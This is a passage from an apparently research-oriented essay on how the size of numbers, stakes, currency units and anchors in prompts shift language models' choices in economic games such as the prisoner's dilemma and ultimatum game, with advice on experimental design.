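With the smallest penalties, "selfish" agents cooperated more than "cooperative" ones in all five models. At larger scales, the cooperative agents cooperated more in Claude and Gemini, and the difference nearly vanished in GPT. In Grok and Qwen3, the selfish agents cooperated more at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous, because a cooperative suspect could be one who cooperates with the interrogators. They also ran a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but left it out of the main results because its provider offered it only as a preview. It cooperated more under the cooperative persona at all ten scales.

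An experimenter who checks only a model's overall rate can miss this kind of change. Claude's overall rate barely moved when the scale changed from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.25, going from 0.379 to 0.371. But the persona differences imply that the rate for its "cooperative" agents rose from about 0.26 to 0.47, while the rate for its "selfish" agents fell from about 0.50 to 0.27.

The experiment doesn't show why the reversal happens where it does. A model might, for example, treat numbers between 0 and 1 as probabilities, but no condition tests this.

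### Differences between prompt languages

The effect of scale also depended on the prompt's language. Grok's range was 0.855 in English and 0.381 in Chinese. As λ rose from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rate rose from 0.45 to 0.86 in English but fell from 0.75 to 0.55 in French. Every model except Claude had its largest range in English. Each rate for a single language and scale comes from only 40 games, so small differences, such as Qwen3's range of 0.083 in French against 0.124 in Arabic, may be noise.

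The Arabic and Chinese translations of the prompts mistakenly tell the agent to maximise its reward, even though they describe the outcomes as penalties. A model that takes the goal sentence literally might look for large numbers instead of small ones. The prompts came from *FAIRGAME* (2025), a software framework for running games between language models, and the researchers left them unchanged to match the published protocol.

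The mistake is the same at all ten scales, so a change across scales within Arabic or Chinese is still a response to the numbers. But a difference between Chinese and English could come from the language, the mistake or both, and the mistake may matter more at some number sizes than at others. The comparison of GPT's English and French results doesn't have this problem, though the two translations could still differ in tone or emphasis.

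### Why size might matter

Han and colleagues offer four explanations, and several could be true at once. One is that the story, the persona and the goal sentence don't scale with the penalties. In the formula value = g + a × points, this text contributes to g, so the numbers should gain weight against it as λ rises. Qwen3's persona effect fits this explanation fairly well, since it shrank from about −0.9 at the smallest scales to −0.57 at λ = 1,000. Claude's doesn't fit, because it jumped from −0.232 to +0.206 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, then stayed between 0.158 and 0.277 while the penalties grew another 4,000-fold. A gradual shift in weight is unlikely to produce a sudden reversal followed by a plateau. Running the game without the story or the personas would be a better test.

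Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, could also explain the effect of size. It differs between companies, which might be why Grok and Qwen3 responded to the personas in the wrong direction. But they did so at every scale, so this is evidence that models interpret instructions differently, and only weak evidence about the effect of size. Comparing an open model before and after post-training would be a better test.

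The models may also have learned from human writing that large amounts deserve more care than small ones, but if so, they learned a distorted version. In experiments with people, higher stakes usually have modest effects that are consistent in direction within a given game and appear mainly when the stakes are large relative to income. The models' choices shifted in different directions, and they shifted most across amounts that would all seem trivial to a person.

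There is some evidence that models respond to money roughly as people do. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine post-trained models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. Their ratings rose less than proportionally with the amount, and the curve was flatter than the standard estimate for people, which comes from choices instead of ratings. A curve of this kind would not by itself make rescaling matter. If an amount x has the value x^ρ, with ρ a constant below 1, then multiplying every amount by λ multiplies every value by λ^ρ, so the order of the options stays the same.

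Scale could also matter through random error. An agent that makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake would choose the better-paying option more reliably as λ grew. The researchers simulated a population in which players tend to imitate more successful ones, and a larger λ made players more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. Constant defectors made up 27% of the population at the smallest scale and virtually all of it at the largest. For the five language models together, the share of sequences resembling constant defection instead fell from 44% to 28%, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

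### How models read numbers

The remaining explanation is the numbers themselves. Payoffs below 1 are rare in text about rewards, and models split them into different tokens from whole numbers, which would fit the concentration of changes at the small end of the grid.

Han and colleagues ran one control for notation, using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in which they printed the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, so that 0.20 became 0.200. The extra decimal place changed cooperation by 0.007 at λ = 0.1 and by 0.011 at λ = 1, neither distinguishable from chance. With three decimal places throughout, moving from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1 changed cooperation by 0.096, so the size of the numbers affected Gemini's cooperation even when their format stayed the same. The control doesn't cover other models or larger changes of notation, such as 2 instead of 2.00 or words instead of digits.

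Models also split whole numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's open models and newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 200 is one token but 2000 is split into 200 and 0. They link this grouping to GPT-5's errors in adding long numbers. If GPT-5.4 Nano works the same way, the penalties at λ = 100 (200 and 600) are one token each, and those at λ = 1,000 (2000 and 6000) are two. Yet its cooperation barely changed between the two settings (0.663 and 0.653).

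Models may also compare decimals incorrectly. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the well-known false claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 to models comparing the tokens after the decimal point, 11 and 9. In the prisoner's dilemma this could happen only at λ = 0.01, where the penalties are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, because at the other scales no penalty has more than one decimal place. A model that treated 0.06 as larger than 0.1 would have a reason to cooperate more, because it would rank a lone cooperator's penalty as lighter than that of two defectors, but Grok and GPT cooperated least at that scale.

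Researchers have also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between hidden states for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The spacing was roughly logarithmic, so 2 was about as far from 20 as 20 was from 200. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similarly compressed number line. This compression probably comes from the training text, where small numbers are much more common. Cacioli's estimates from a sample of 500,000 web documents imply that a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often.

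Logarithmic spacing should make rescaling less of a problem. Multiplying 2, 6 and 10 by λ adds log λ to each logarithm, so the gaps between them stay the same. Zero is an exception, because it stays the same while the other penalties change. Cacioli did not test numbers below 1, where the cooperation rates changed most. Cacioli also found that a model with logarithmic spacing was not necessarily good at comparing quantities.

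Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that six open models placed numbers with different numbers of digits, such as 9 and 10 or 99 and 100, further apart than their sizes would suggest. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) likewise finds that models mix a number's value with its string of digits. In the original penalties, the number of digits changes between 6 and 10. Multiplying by a power of ten keeps the change in the same position (60 and 100), doubling moves it to between 4 and 12, and multiplying by 5 removes it (10, 30 and 50).

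Grok's dip at λ = 100 is hard to explain this way, because the penalties there (200, 600 and 1000) have the same leading digits, and the same break, as those at λ = 10 and λ = 1,000.

A model can often recover a number's size from unusual notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear formula applied to the hidden states of Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave almost exactly the right size for decimals and for numbers in scientific notation. It was much less accurate for numbers in scientific papers, where numbers have many different roles.

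How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter more when it has to write them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers and separately varied how the question and the answer were split. Models that wrote their answers digit by digit learned far more reliably than models that wrote each answer as one token, and how the question was split made little difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model only reads the numbers and then names an option, so the split may matter less there than in an experiment that asks for a price or a bid. An experiment that asks for a price or a bid should at least report how each model splits numbers. Only about 10% of the 120 papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed did so.

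### An experiment in which size did not matter

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and told them to maximise their points. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 and by 10 produced no qualitative change in the choices of five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

The prompt also included how similar the other player's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0% to 100%. Without this information, current models defect nearly every time, so any effect of rescaling would be hard to detect. With it, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 went from defecting at 0% to cooperating at 100% at all three scales. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of rescaling.

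This does not contradict the larger study. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples per decision, so they could have missed small or moderate shifts, and they used only whole numbers up to 30. The changes between λ = 1 and λ = 10 were also fairly small in the other experiment, at most 0.07 in any model.

The designs also differ in that Kundu and colleagues had the models reason in writing before they answered, and used a prompt with no crime story or personas. The written reasoning may be important because working through the payoffs step by step can show that 30 against 20 is the same comparison as 3 against 2. Running the ten-round game with written reasoning, especially at λ = 0.1 and 0.01, would show whether reasoning removes the effect.

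Han and colleagues also suggest a version in which the prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers. Kundu and colleagues tried this in their own game. The models behaved much as they had with numbers, although they cooperated less at intermediate levels of similarity. In their written reasoning, the models replaced the ranks with numbers, usually the standard 0, 1, 2 and 3, so removing numbers from a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will decide without them.

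### Which numbers to use

Whole numbers in the tens are a reasonable default, for example a budget of 200 with prices between 10 and 60. Hundreds and thousands are probably fine for most models, but Grok's dip is a reason to check them. Fractions are best avoided, especially when every amount is 1 or less. If the real prices are fractions, as with a computing service that charges $0.002 per request, the experimenter can state them in thousandths of a dollar. This changes both the currency label and the size of the numbers, so either could cause a difference in results from the original version.

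It helps to choose amounts that stay whole numbers at every planned scale. Prices of 20 and 50 with a budget of 1,000 can be divided by 10 without producing a fraction, but a price of 5 can't.

An experiment should use at least three sizes, such as the original amounts, those amounts times 10, and those amounts times 100. Powers of ten keep the leading digits the same, so a change in choices is more likely to come from size. Adding a scale factor such as 3 or 7 shows whether the particular digits matter. The number of decimal places and the use of commas should be the same throughout. Zeros don't scale, but in a game like this one, adding 1 to every penalty before rescaling removes the zero without changing the players' incentives.

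Each conversation should use stakes of only one size. In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) presented three older models with three prisoner's dilemmas in a row, each with different stakes. Cooperation was highest in the first game and lowest in the last, whether the stakes went up or down. A researcher who had always presented the smallest amounts first would have mistaken this decline for an effect of size.

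Running one size twice gives an estimate of how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The experimenter should then compare sizes separately for each model, persona and language, and count unusable answers at each size. In the ten-scale experiment, the software recorded a defection when it couldn't interpret a reply after three attempts. This never happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the surviving records don't show how often it happened at each scale for the other models. Expense is seldom a good reason to skip these checks, since the whole study cost less than $160.

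This advice relies heavily on one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the players minimise penalties in a crime story. Three of the five models were small, inexpensive versions, and none reasoned at length before answering. Larger models that calculate payoffs may be less sensitive to the size of the numbers. A model that spends a budget on tasks or conversation topics has no payoff table to work through, and we can infer little from this game about whether the size of the numbers would affect its choices more or less.

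## Telling larger stakes from larger numbers

Raising a prize from $10 to $10,000 multiplies the number by a thousand and, for anyone who values dollars, the stakes as well. If the prize rises from 10 points to 10,000 points but is worth $10 in both cases, only the number changes. A person might sensibly take fewer risks with $10,000 than with $10, but has no such reason to treat 10,000 points differently from 10 points when both are worth $10.

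Economists distinguish an amount's nominal value, which is the number written on it, from its real value, which is what it can obtain. The stakes of a choice are the real value that depends on it. When Han and colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma at ten scales, they raised the nominal penalties without stating what a penalty of 2 or 2,000 would mean for a player, so a model could have taken the stakes to be higher too. Experiments on stake size usually use dollars or rupees, where the stakes and the numbers always rise together.

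### Salaries, houses and an armchair

In *Money Illusion*, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) used survey questions to study how people react to inflation. They found that people tend to judge money by its nominal value, which they called money illusion. In their view, people often think in nominal and real terms at once, and the nominal amount biases their judgment.

In one of their problems, Ann and Barbara each start a job at $30,000. After a year, Ann gets a 2% raise when there is no inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise when inflation is 4%. Ann's salary now buys 2% more and Barbara's about 1% more. Most participants (71%) saw that Ann was doing better in economic terms. But 64% thought Barbara was happier, and 65% thought Ann was more likely to leave for another job.

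In another problem, three people each buy a house for $200,000 and sell it a year later. Adam sells for $154,000 after prices in general have fallen by 25%, so he needed only $150,000 to break even. Ben sells for $198,000 with no inflation. Carl sells for $246,000 after 25% inflation, so he needed $250,000 to break even. Adam is the only one who made a gain after adjusting for inflation, yet 53% of participants ranked his deal last and 48% ranked Carl's first.

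In a third problem, which is almost exactly a rescaling with λ = 1.25, all salaries, benefits and prices rise by 25% in six months. An armchair that the participant was planning to buy goes from $400 to $500. Only 55% said they would be as likely to buy it as before, and 38% said they would be less likely. When the same price change applied to a desk they were planning to sell, 43% said they would be more likely to sell. *Are individuals in China prone to money illusion?*, by Mees and Franses, repeats the study in China and finds money illusion there too, although the Chinese participants were often somewhat more likely to rely on real values.

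Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, gave seven of the problems to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question ten times in separate chats, giving 60 answers per question. This table compares how often people and models gave the answer that follows from nominal values.

| Question | Answer that nominal values suggest | People | Models |
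|---|---|---|---|
| Who is doing better in economic terms? | Barbara | 29% | 2% |
| Who is happier? | Barbara | 64% | 53% |
| Who is more likely to leave her job? | Ann | 65% | 18% |
| Who made the best deal on a house? | Carl | 48% | 2% |
| Would you still buy the armchair? | less likely | 38% | 33% |
| Would you still sell the desk? | more likely | 43% | 30% |

The models almost never made a mistake about who was doing better in economic terms or who made the best deal on a house. They did worse on a problem about two booksellers. Tom's shop bought copies of a book for $20 each and sold them for $44. Joe's shop bought the same book a year later for $22, after 10% inflation, and sold it for $45. Both shops paid the same in real terms, but Tom's nominal profit was $24 a copy and Joe's was $23. The models judged that Tom had made the better deal in 77% of their answers, as did 87% of people.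 Ciganovic and colleagues interpret this as putting nominal profit ahead of real profit.

The question about happiness, by contrast, asks what somebody else feels. If people do suffer from money illusion, "Barbara" may be the right prediction, and a model can give it without having the illusion itself.

The armchair and desk problem is better evidence because the model makes its own choice after earnings and prices both rise by 25%. About a third of the answers changed with the nominal price. The problem doesn't mention savings, though, so some of these changes may be reasonable. Someone who had saved $400 in cash for the armchair could no longer afford it, and might want to sell the desk to make up the difference. Anyone repeating the experiment should state that savings have also risen by 25%.

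In a problem about contracts, wording affected the models more than it affected people. A seller of computer systems can fix a price of $1,200 now or accept the market price in two years, which is riskier in dollars but safer in real terms. When the description emphasised real profit, all 60 of the models' answers favoured the market price, as did 81% of people. When it emphasised the number of dollars, 60% of the models' answers and 59% of people did. Some of this change is reasonable, because only the first description includes the fact that the seller's costs will follow inflation.

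Ciganovic and colleagues call their study exploratory. They combined the answers of all six models, so the 33% of answers that were less likely to buy the armchair could have come from two models that always answered this way or from six that sometimes did. In some answers, the models also identified the question as a test of money illusion and cited the 1997 study, so they may have done well partly because their training data covered it. A version with new stories and new numbers would be harder to recognise.

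This seems to be the only direct test of money illusion in language models so far, and Ciganovic and colleagues knew of no earlier one. The closest related work, *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025), gave GPT-3.5 recent price rises for food, energy and other goods and had it answer the Bank of England's household survey on inflation. Its answers were close to official statistics over short horizons, but it had no consistent model of how consumer prices as a whole behave. A model with that weakness could misjudge what an amount buys even if it chose only by real value. However, GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and it was estimating inflation, not making choices about money.

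### When other players may have the illusion

The economist Wassily Leontief defined money illusion in 1936 as a violation of the rule that choices stay the same when all prices and incomes change in proportion. Fehr and Tyran (2000), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, explain that the rule assumes people care only about real amounts and notice that a proportional change leaves their options the same. A language model could violate either assumption, by treating a high balance as success or by miscalculating what the balance buys.

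Fehr and Tyran thought that money illusion might have large effects even if few people had it. They considered an economy in which the real profit of firm i is

π_i = π_i(P_i / P̄, M / P̄).

P_i is the firm's own price, P̄ is the average price, and M is the money supply. Multiplying all three by λ leaves both ratios, and therefore the profit, unchanged. If the money supply halves, every firm should halve its price.

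But suppose some firms keep their old price, and the others do best when they stay fairly close to the average. For example, suppose the price was 20 before the change, and the best price afterwards is 5 plus half the average. If all firms understand the situation, they charge 10, since 5 + 10/2 = 10. If one firm in five keeps charging 20, the others do best by charging about 11.70, and the average is about 13.30. The average would have been 12 if the others had charged 10 regardless, so the firms without the illusion slow the adjustment by choosing the price that is best for them.

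Fehr and Tyran had people play a price-setting game with payoffs stated in either nominal or real terms. After a fall in the money supply that everyone knew was coming, prices came down much more slowly when participants saw nominal payoffs. Most of the delay came from participants expecting others to be slow to cut prices, and only a small part came from their own mistakes. Prices adjusted with much less delay after a rise in the money supply. Fehr and Tyran attribute this asymmetry to people who use nominal payoffs as a rough guide to real ones, and so dislike cutting prices when this lowers their nominal payoffs.

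Later experiments found related effects. In Fehr and Tyran (2004), *Money Illusion and Coordination Failure*, stating payoffs in nominal terms led groups to settle on an equilibrium that was worse for everyone than another they could have reached. In *Money Illusion and Nominal Inertia in Experimental Asset Markets*, the experimenters changed an asset's nominal value but kept its real value constant. Prices adjusted quickly when the nominal value rose, but slowly and incompletely when it fell.

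Economists disagree about how much of the delay in the first experiment was money illusion. In a comment on *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Petersen and Winn (2014) built on its design and found no evidence that people chose a high nominal payoff over a high real one. When several choices gave the same maximum real payoff, participants used the nominal payoff to pick among them. Petersen and Winn attribute most of the delay to the difficulty of the task. Fehr and Tyran (2014) reply that this interpretation is misleading and that both sets of data show money illusion affecting people's expectations.

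The same disagreement could arise over a language model. If a model behaves differently when the numbers grow, it may be responding to the size of the numbers themselves, or it may be less able to work with them. If several copies of a model trade or set prices together, small responses to nominal value could add up, as they did in the example with the firms, and testing one copy alone would not reveal this.

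An unfamiliar unit could make money illusion stronger or hide it. Shen and Urminsky (2013) describe two lines of research that make opposite predictions about a traveller who sees a hotel room priced at either 138 or 344 Brazilian reais. Work on money illusion suggests the traveller will rely too much on the face value, while other work suggests people make too little use of a number when they have nothing to compare it with. A model given "344 points" in a prompt is in a similar position. Whether it responds to the number may depend on what else is in the prompt, such as other prices or an exchange rate.

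### More dollars per point

Wang and colleagues tested stake size in a budget experiment with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the risk task, a model divided 100 points between two assets. Each asset had its own rate in dollars per point, and a coin flip decided which one paid out. In the social task, the model divided the points between itself and someone else, with a separate rate for each. The rates changed over 25 rounds, and each model completed the set of rounds 100 times.

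The researchers then multiplied the dollars per point by 10, 100 or 1,000 and kept the endowment at 100 points. If an asset originally paid $0.80 per point, investing all 100 points in it could earn $80, or $80,000 with the largest multiplier.

The critical cost efficiency index measured how consistent each set of 25 choices was. It counts a chosen bundle as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The score is the highest e at which these preferences don't contradict each other. A score of 1 means the choices fit a single stable goal, while a score of 0.80 means removing the contradictions requires ignoring cost differences of up to 20% of the budget.

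Qwen's choices became less consistent as the payoffs grew.

| Dollars per point | Risk task | Social task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| × 10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| × 100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| × 1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

Every score except 0.991 was significantly lower than the original. In comparable risk experiments, groups of people average between 0.881 and 0.980, so Qwen went from the top of the human range to well below it. Putting all 25 decisions in a single prompt lowered Qwen's risk score even more, to 0.739.

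Wang and colleagues describe a decline with stake size only for Qwen. At the original payoffs, GPT-4o scored 1.000 in the risk task and 0.994 in the social task, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 and 0.999. Llama, which is about as small as Qwen, scored 0.953 and 0.968. Even if a model scored 1 at every payoff size, that would not show that payoff size had no effect on its choices, because it could divide its points differently at each size and still be consistent within each set of 25 rounds.

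Higher stakes alone don't explain Qwen's result well. They could make a careful investor spread the points more evenly, but they give no reason to make contradictory choices, because all 25 rounds in a set had the same multiplier. If anything, a larger reward should encourage people to think harder and make fewer mistakes. The larger numbers may have made the arithmetic harder for a small model.

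Another possible cause is a worked example in the prompt, which gave returns of $0.80 and $0.20 per point. The researchers did not rescale it, so with the largest multiplier an asset that used to pay $0.80 per point paid $800, while the example still showed $0.80. Qwen may have been responding to the mismatch. Rescaling the example would test this.

A further condition could separate the effect of larger stakes from that of larger numbers. The model would receive 100,000 points, each worth a thousandth of the original dollar value, so the most it could earn would stay the same. If its consistency also fell in this condition, the higher stakes could not be the cause.

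### Dividing $10 and dividing $10,000

Most research on stake size uses the ultimatum game, where rejecting the proposed split leaves both players with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount and the proposer should offer as little as possible, regardless of the size of the sum.

People respond to larger stakes. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues with 916 villagers in northeast India. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share, and responders became less likely to reject low offers. This makes sense for people who value both money and fairness, since turning down 10% of 20 rupees costs almost nothing, while turning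 down 10% of 20,000 rupees costs 160 hours' wages. However, other researchers warned in a later review that the sample was too small to show how general the pattern is.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (February 2026), Araujo and Uhlig tested six models with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The models stated how much they would offer as proposers and the lowest share they would accept as responders. The prompts varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. The next table gives the shares implied by the paper's regressions, averaged over these versions.

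| Model | Offer at $10 | Offer at $10,000 | Lowest share accepted at $10 | Lowest share accepted at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41% | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 32% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 44% | 43% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 29% | 6% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 54% | 46% | 47% |

Four of the six models kept more for themselves when the sum was larger. GPT-5 mini hardly changed, and Gemma gave away more. Only DeepSeek and the smaller Llama resembled the Indian villagers in both roles, offering less and accepting less. Gemma accepted less but offered more, so it can't have been adjusting its offers to responders that would behave like it.

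These averages are misleading as measures of how each model responds to stakes, because the results differed greatly between versions of the prompt. When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, the share it offered fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. In the other three versions, the share stayed almost the same at every sum. The share Gemma offered also fell steeply when it played for itself against an AI, but it rose by about 29 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum when Gemma advised a person facing an AI.

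In April 2026, Polachek and colleagues published a test of ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Andersen and colleagues' instructions and sums, plus one of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in every condition. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew, and it offered 2% on average, compared with 19% for the Indian participants. DeepSeek-R1 offered about 4%, and its share barely changed for sums above 20 rupees. In the other eight models, the share rose at some steps and fell at others, though most trended slightly downward overall.

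This zigzag pattern is difficult to explain by stakes alone, because the stakes rise at every step. Some of the models may have been responding to particular numbers. The models also had little incentive to make generous offers, since the instructions explained that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum.

Polachek and colleagues also included the dictator game, where the other player can't reject the split. A proposer who worries about rejection should give less in this game than in the ultimatum game. Five of the models did, but the other five, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave more. Gemini's falling offers in the ultimatum game therefore probably don't come from a calculation about which offers a responder would reject at higher stakes.

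The prompts also stated how much money the model already had, either nothing or 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered less when they had the 493 rupees, and the effect was large in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth among people. If the sum to divide rises from 200 to 2,000 rupees and only the exchange rate is supposed to change, the initial 493 rupees must also become 4,930, which is easy to overlook.

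A split of a very large sum can look unfair and still be reasonable to accept. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the first player in an ultimatum game obtained almost 79% of $10 billion, partly because the second player would accept a large sum right away. The remaining 21% is about $2.1 billion, which few people would turn down to punish an unfair split. Accepting the same share of 10 billion points worth $10 in total would be harder to justify, since the second player would get only about $2.10.

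None of these studies included such a condition. They show that many models respond when a prompt offers more dollars or rupees, but not whether the models respond to the value of the money or to the digits.

### Crossing the number of points with their value

Experimental economists often pay participants in experimental currency units, points that convert into money at an announced exchange rate. This lets an experimenter vary the number of points and their total value separately. The smallest useful design has four conditions, with these exchange rates.

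| | 100 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $1 in total | 1 cent per point | 0.01 cents per point |
| Worth $100 in total | $1 per point | 1 cent per point |

Only the numbers change along a row, and only the stakes change down a column. Studies that use only dollars, or only one exchange rate, compare the top left cell with the bottom right, which differ in both numbers and stakes.

Suppose the model divides its points with another participant, and the experimenter records the share it gives away. The next table shows some possible patterns, using made-up percentages.

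| What affects the choice | 100 points, $1 | 10,000 points, $1 | 100 points, $100 | 10,000 points, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stakes only | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Numbers only | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 40 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Value of one point | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Numbers, at low stakes only | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

If neither stakes nor number size matters, the experimenter can report the share that the model gives away without accounting for the size of the endowment, at least within this range. If only stakes matter, the model is responding to what the points are worth, and the experimenter should report their dollar value with the result. If only number size matters, the model shows money illusion, and the share depends on an arbitrary choice by the experimenter. If both matter, the experimenter can estimate and report each effect separately.

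In three of these patterns, the share falls from 40% in the first condition to 30% in the last, so a study with only those two conditions could not distinguish them. In the pattern where the value of one point matters, the same study would show no effect, even though the share differs by 20 percentage points between the two middle conditions.

That pattern has two possible explanations. The model may be less generous with valuable points, or larger numbers may make it more generous and larger stakes less generous by the same amount. Experimenters can't tell these apart with this design, because the total value is always the number of points times the value of each. Varying how the prompt states the exchange rate helps. "Your 10,000 points are worth $1 in total" avoids the fraction in "each point is worth $0.0001", so running both versions shows whether the fraction is responsible.

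The last pattern is an interaction, where the effect of the numbers depends on the stakes. It could mean that the model converts more carefully when more money is involved, or that it handles very small exchange rates poorly. Interactions require more data than the other patterns. With 100 runs per condition and a choice between two options that each get about half the answers, the overall effect of numbers has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The interaction, measured as the difference between the effect at $100 and the effect at $1, has a standard error of 10 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 400 runs per condition.

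The experimenter should ask the model how many dollars its endowment was worth, but only after it has chosen, because asking earlier would draw its attention to real value and could remove the effect. The answer helps with the problem on which Fehr and Tyran disagreed with Petersen and Winn. If the model gives the wrong amount, its response to the numbers may come from an arithmetic mistake. If it gives the right amount but still chose differently with 10,000 points, the number seems to have affected its choice for some other reason.

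The total value should also appear in only one place, and worked examples, initial wealth and any minimum offer have to use the same exchange rate as the endowment. No money changes hands in any of the four conditions, so any effect of stakes is a response to the stakes described in the prompt. The model might behave differently with a real budget.

The experiment can also use familiar money instead of points. "$1" and "100 cents" have the same value but different numbers, while "100 cents" and "$100" have the same number but different values. Adding "10,000 cents" means that $1 and $100 are each written in both dollars and cents. This version is less precise because the unit's name changes too, but the model doesn't have to learn an exchange rate.

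When points only buy things in a shop inside the environment, prices take the place of the exchange rate. If a model has 100 points and poems are priced at 20 points each, it can buy five. Multiplying the budget and every price by ten changes only the numbers, since the model can still buy five poems with 1,000 points at 200 each. To raise the stakes tenfold, the experimenter can keep either budget and divide every price by ten. The model can then buy 50 poems, at 2 points each with the smaller budget or 20 each with the larger.

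A stated exchange rate is especially useful when a model trades points against something that has no price, such as a conversation topic, because it lets the experimenter control a, the value of one point in the formula value = g + a × points. Suppose the favourite topic pays 10 points and a dull one pays 30, at 1 cent per point. Choosing the favourite then means giving up 20 cents. If the payments rise to 100 and 300 points but the rate falls to 0.1 cents per point, the difference is still 20 cents, so the choice should not change. If the payments rise and the rate stays the same, the difference is $2, and the model may have a good reason to switch to the dull topic.

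Some experiments change the value of the unit partway through, for example by announcing that all balances and prices will be divided by ten. In the price-setting game and the asset market, people adjusted much more easily when nominal amounts went up than when they went down, so it makes sense to test both directions. Whether language models show the same asymmetry is unknown. Experimenters who aren't studying the asymmetry can avoid it by starting a new conversation for every condition.

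## Removing anchors and round-number effects

A prompt with a suitable unit and sensible amounts can still contain a number that influences the answer. Wang and colleagues gave four models a dictator game in which the model divides $100 with another player. The prompt includes an example: "Suppose that you decide to keep $60 and give the other player $40." A model that then gives away $40 may be fairly generous, or it may have copied the example.

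An anchor is a number in the prompt that pulls answers towards itself even though it is irrelevant to the right choice. A point-based prompt can contain anchors in several places.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Possible pull |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $100 to divide | towards 50 or 100 |
| Worked example | keep $60, give $40 | towards 40, or a 60:40 split |
| Price list | a poem for 20 points, listed first | towards bids near 20 |
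| Earlier offer | a seller opens at $2,750 | towards a higher final price |
| Answer grid | 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100 | towards multiples of 5 |

Most of these numbers are also useful information. The endowment is how much the model has, a price determines what it can buy, and a seller's first offer is evidence of what the seller will accept. A model that responds to them isn't necessarily making a mistake. The numbers in a worked example only illustrate the rules, so they are the easiest to change or remove.

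### How to measure anchoring

The usual method is to ask the same question with no anchor, with a low anchor and with a high one. The anchoring index is the shift in the answers as a share of the gap between the anchors:

index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchor did. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25 and 45, so the index was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36.

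The condition without an anchor shows how much each anchor contributed. Suppose a model's median gift in the dictator game is $40 with no example, $34 when the example gives away $10, and $46 when it gives away $60. The anchoring index is (46 − 34)/(60 − 10) = 0.24. Both examples moved the gift by $6, but the low one was $30 away from the original $40 and the high one only $20 away, so the high example had the larger effect relative to its distance. An example that gave away $40 would have had no visible effect on this model, so comparing one example with no example isn't enough to detect anchoring.

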